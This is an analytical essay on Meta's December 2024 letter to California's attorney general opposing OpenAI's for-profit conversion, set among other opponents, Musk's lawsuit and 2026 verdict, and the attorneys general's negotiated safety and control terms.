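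The published evidence falls well short of showing that Zuckerberg and Musk ran a joint campaign. Kwon relied on a New Yorker article about opposition research on Altman. Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating ‘Attacks’* reproduces a passage from it about intermediaries connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid. The passage mentions neither Zuckerberg nor Meta. Kwon also listed attempts to take over the nonprofit, including a proposed merger with Tesla, the 2025 bid and the lawsuit, but these were Musk's actions. In his texts, Zuckerberg gave a friendly warning about a news story and was willing to hear about a bid, which he then stayed out of. Bonta's office told Russell it was reviewing the letter and declined to say more.

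Kwon's letter deserves the same caution as Meta's. In each, a company asked an attorney general to investigate a competitor when an investigation would have been very useful to the company asking.

OpenAI's lawyers used the December text at the trial on 30 April, while cross-examining Musk. His lawyers had tried to exclude the exchanges, calling them "tangential and prejudicial" and an attempt to turn the jury against him by association with Zuckerberg. The objection had some merit, because Zuckerberg's support for the lawsuit could not help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, though it may have helped OpenAI portray the case as an attack by competitors.

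The bid was probably more dangerous to Musk, because he had offered to buy assets that he said belonged to a charity. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, reports that Musk's lawyers accidentally let in evidence about it the same day by failing to object to a document.

### Does the motive matter?

Meta's motive is a good reason to check its facts, because a company that wants to hurt a competitor will tend to choose and describe facts in the most damaging way. Meta's mistakes about OpenAI's fundraising and donors' profits both helped its case, but it quoted the certificate of incorporation fairly.

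The legal argument doesn't depend on Meta's honesty in the same way. Whether a charity may part with its property for less than fair value depends on the certificate and the law, regardless of who wrote to Bonta. Amelia Martella, who runs Fordham University's Corporate Law Center, similarly separated Musk's argument from his motives when she discussed him with Rogelberg in 2025. She did not necessarily disagree with Musk that the restructuring was probably bad for humanity, but she thought he was probably also trying to control all the successful AI companies.

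Motive matters much more when someone asks for authority. When Bonta's office refused Musk relator status in April 2025, it said it did not see how his action would serve the state's public interest, according to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, added that, as a general rule, a relator has no personal stake in the outcome, MLex reports. The rule makes sense because a relator helps decide what to demand on the public's behalf, and someone who hopes to own the assets may demand the wrong things. Meta didn't ask to be a relator itself. Whatever Meta's reasons for writing, Bonta could look into the 2019 transfer, as it suggested, and ignore its request for a pause.

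## How did the letter fit into the wider opposition, and what came of its requests?

Meta joined an opposition that was already almost a year old, and it got little of what it asked for. Bonta reviewed the conversion, but he had started before Meta wrote. He did not make OpenAI pause its business, and he refused to let Musk sue on the public's behalf. OpenAI dropped its plan to take the business out of the nonprofit's control, but there is no sign that it did so because of Meta.

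### What the opponents wanted

The organised opposition began after OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023. The nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, almost all of OpenAI's employees took his side, and he got his job back within days. Public Citizen concluded that the business was now running the charity. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, wrote to Bonta in January 2024 and four more times that year. He sent the last letter on 17 December, five days after Meta's.

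| Opponent | Main step | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | Letters from January 2024 | Dissolve the nonprofit and pay its value to independent charities |
| Musk | Lawsuit in August 2024, injunction request in November | Stop the conversion and later undo the for-profit structure |
| Meta | Letter in December 2024 | Stop the conversion and pause all for-profit activity |
| More than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups | Petition on 9 April 2025 | Value the charitable assets and move them to independent charities |
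| Former OpenAI employees | Brief in Musk's case, April 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control |

All of them thought OpenAI was putting a charity's property or purpose at risk, but they disagreed about the remedy. According to CalMatters, Weissman thought OpenAI should lose its nonprofit status and have to operate as a for-profit business. This was nearly the opposite of the pause Meta requested. Weissman did not object to OpenAI making money as long as it first paid the public for what it had taken over.

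The former employees wanted to preserve the nonprofit's control over the business, which Weissman considered worthless. In their brief, they called it a "fundamental safeguard ensuring OpenAI would never stray" from its mission. The 2023 crisis supports Weissman's pessimism, because the directors used their strongest power and then had to back down. But a charity can replace weak directors far more easily than it could buy back control of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

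The April petitioners were more moderate than OpenAI made them sound. One of them, Fred Blackwell, runs the San Francisco Foundation, a large community foundation. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* quotes him: "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit." He wanted a proper account of the assets and an independent charity at the end of the process. In the petition itself, the signers took a tougher position and asked Bonta to halt the restructuring as OpenAI then planned it.

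Opponents had also hoped the state legislature would help. A California bill, AB 501, would have blocked the conversion, but its sponsor's office rewrote it to deal with aircraft liens. According to KQED, the office said the subject was complex and needed more time. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of OpenAI, suspected lobbyists were behind the change but offered no proof. Without a new law, the opponents had to rely on the attorneys general and the courts.

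Meta's closest ally was Musk. Both ran competing AI businesses and complained about competition as well as charity. Tech.co's *Musk and Altman Agree to Fast Track Their AI Lawsuit* reports Musk's argument that the conversion would create a monopoly and stamp out competitors. But Musk was also an OpenAI founder and donor, so Meta was the only opponent in the table whose sole evident stake was commercial.

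### How OpenAI used its competitors against its other critics

The petitioners claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, that it was violating its federal tax status, and that sweeping remedies were justified. OpenAI replied to the petition on 15 May 2025. Its lawyers told Bonta that these positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall".

The petitioners' arguments resembled Meta's, but that is little evidence of where the petitioners got their ideas. Public Citizen had been telling Bonta for 11 months before Meta wrote that OpenAI was neglecting its charitable duties. Bonta's own deputy had also raised the main charity-law point before Meta did, so if there was any borrowing, Meta borrowed from them.

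OpenAI had a better point about Musk's $97.4 billion bid, which the petitioners had cited when discussing what the charity's assets were worth. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham, and a bid is weak evidence of value if the bidder doesn't expect anyone to accept it. Still, the petitioners were asking for a proper valuation, which would have been the obvious way to check Musk's figure.

Five months after Meta told Bonta that the conversion would be unfair to companies like itself, OpenAI's lawyers told him that competition made restructuring necessary. As an example, they cited Meta's plan to spend as much as $65 billion on AI in 2025. They attacked Musk by name but never referred to Meta's letter.

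In 2025 OpenAI also used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring, looking for suspected links to him. One was Encode, a small AI-policy group that had supported Musk's request for an injunction. That October, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home and that OpenAI wanted his private communications with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He said Musk was not involved in Encode. OpenAI's Jason Kwon answered that Encode's support for Musk had raised questions about who was funding it.

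It is reasonable to ask a group that intervenes in a lawsuit whether a party is funding it, but much harder to justify demanding its correspondence with legislators on that ground. Answering such a subpoena is expensive for a small nonprofit, and other critics would have noticed that. Meta had enough lawyers to fight its own subpoena without much difficulty.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's request for an injunction was pending when Meta wrote. Gonzalez Rogers denied it in March 2025. She would not stop the conversion before a trial when she was so unsure whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. Musk and OpenAI then agreed to speed up the case. OpenAI completed its recapitalization in October 2025, so when the trial began in late April 2026, Musk was trying to undo a restructuring he had hoped to prevent.

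*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to unwind the for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman off the board. Musk was no longer asking for the money for himself, which answered one objection to his representing the public, but he still owned a competitor that would benefit if the court dismantled OpenAI.

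The jury heard three weeks of evidence and decided the case on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and filed in federal court on 5 August 2024, so his claims were too late if they had arisen before August 2021. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and the profit caps were removed.

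That date was a problem for Musk. OpenAI had told Bonta in May 2025 that its capped-profit subsidiary was still in place, and the recapitalization that replaced it came five months later. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to settle the timing question herself because the two sides disagreed about the facts. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, finding that Musk's claims came too late. They rejected the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach for the same reason.

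The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the verdict form shows the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". Musk posted that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity.

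Nobody can say how they would have answered the others. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and started selling the Picassos. He also confronted Brockman with an old journal entry saying that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. The entry is embarrassing, but it is better evidence of how Brockman thought he should treat Musk than of what OpenAI owed the public.

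Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him as saying that the outcome set "a precedent to loot charities". His complaint resembles Meta's warning, but a finding that one donor sued too late gives a founder little reason to think he can loot a charity, because someone else might sue in time.

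The Decoder reports that Musk had announced an appeal, although its headline says he was already appealing. No Ninth Circuit ruling has been reported since. His appeal would be difficult, because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for this one that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Even if he won, he would probably need another trial to prove that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

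### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general achieved more than Musk without going to trial. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Its lawyers told Bonta that the board had decided this after talking to civic leaders, his office and Delaware's. They had reason to flatter him, but the explanation is plausible because he could have sued OpenAI as the investors' deadline approached.

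Under the revised plan, the capped-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation. On paper, the nonprofit would have substantial powers over it. The nonprofit alone would appoint its directors and could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale of the company or a change to its mission. The plan would also remove the caps on profits and give the nonprofit shares in return.

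In a September 2025 letter, Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to reject OpenAI's plan, calling it "arguably a worsening" of the existing arrangement. The nonprofit would control the company and probably be its largest shareholder, so the company would answer to almost nobody else. If the nonprofit's directors did whatever the company wanted, nobody would be left to stop them.

Weissman supported this with examples of OpenAI putting profit first. In one, Altman had called for regulation in 2023, but by 2025 OpenAI wanted the federal government to override state AI laws. This is weak evidence, because a charity's directors could sincerely hold either view. Altman's reported plan to co-found a brain-interface company, Merge Labs, with money from OpenAI's venture arm was more troubling, because he sat on the nonprofit's board and might profit personally. Public Citizen acknowledged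 that the details were unclear.

Bonta did not reject the plan. On 28 October 2025, he announced in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that "extensive negotiations" had produced concessions. OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, give priority to safety and stay in California. The law already required the first. Staying in California matters to the state's economy and perhaps to Bonta's ability to supervise the company, but it does little for the rest of humanity.

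The safety terms, which Jennings set out in her own announcement in Delaware the same day, were more specific and included rules that an ordinary public benefit corporation does not have. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit can require the company to reduce a risk or stop it from releasing a model.

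The former employees therefore got most of what they wanted, at least formally. Public Citizen and the petitioners did not get an independent charity, since the shares went to the same nonprofit that controls the company. The terms can't determine whether that nonprofit will ever use its power to stop a profitable release, because that depends on who sits on its board.

### Meta's four requests

Meta's first request was for a review of the conversion, and it effectively got one. Bonta investigated OpenAI's original plan and then its revised one. The nonprofit kept control, as Meta might have wished, but the company also removed its profit caps and became easier to invest in, which was a poor result for a competitor. By the time of the verdict, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

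The second request was for an inquiry into past transfers, but Bonta does not appear to have published any finding about whether the nonprofit received fair value in 2019. The verdict contained no such finding either. The three-year limit on Musk's claims does not apply to the attorney general, who has ten years to sue over a charitable trust under Section 12596 of California's Government Code. He could in principle still sue over the 2019 transfer until 2029, but he seems unlikely to do so after negotiating terms with OpenAI.

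Bonta did not order the pause in for-profit activity that Meta also requested. OpenAI said in May 2025 that more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT, and it kept raising money throughout the investigation. None of the main nonprofit critics had made a pause their central demand, and Public Citizen assumed in its proposal that the business would continue.

Meta's last request had two parts, and Bonta did neither. He negotiated with OpenAI instead of taking the direct action Meta had urged, though the possibility of a lawsuit must have helped him. In April 2025 his office refused Musk relator status and wrote that questions about OpenAI's federal tax exemption were for the Internal Revenue Service to determine, a point OpenAI repeated to Bonta a month later. This also weakened Meta's appeal to a state official, because its warning about startups abusing tax-deductible donations was largely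 a complaint about federal tax law.

### Did the letter make any difference?

Probably not much came of the letter's requests. Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, so the investigation began around April 2024, nearly eight months before Meta's letter and before the first reports of the conversion in September 2024. He may have been rounding, or his office may have been looking at OpenAI more generally before there was a conversion plan, but either way the investigation was under way when Meta wrote.

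Public Citizen has a better claim than Meta to have prompted the investigation. It had written to Bonta twice by April 2024, and Musk had filed an earlier version of his lawsuit in a California court that February. Both acted before Meta did, but timing alone doesn't prove that either influenced Bonta.

No official appears to have credited Meta publicly. Bonta attributed the concessions to his office's investigation and negotiations, and OpenAI attributed its change of plan to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. These accounts are limited evidence that the letter had little influence, because neither Bonta nor OpenAI had any reason to credit Meta. An attorney general would not want to seem to favor one technology company over another, and OpenAI was unlikely to admit yielding to a competitor.

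The requests that set Meta apart from the nonprofit critics, the pause and the endorsement of Musk, are a better test of its influence. If Bonta had been paying special attention to Meta, he might have acted on one of them, but he did nothing about the pause and decided against the endorsement. Several others had also asked for the steps he did take.

The letter may still have had some influence that left no trace. It put the conversion in the news at an awkward time for OpenAI and showed Bonta that a very large company would support him if he took a hard line. It also gave OpenAI another reason to portray its critics as allies of its competitors, though Musk's lawsuit and bid would have given it plenty of material anyway.
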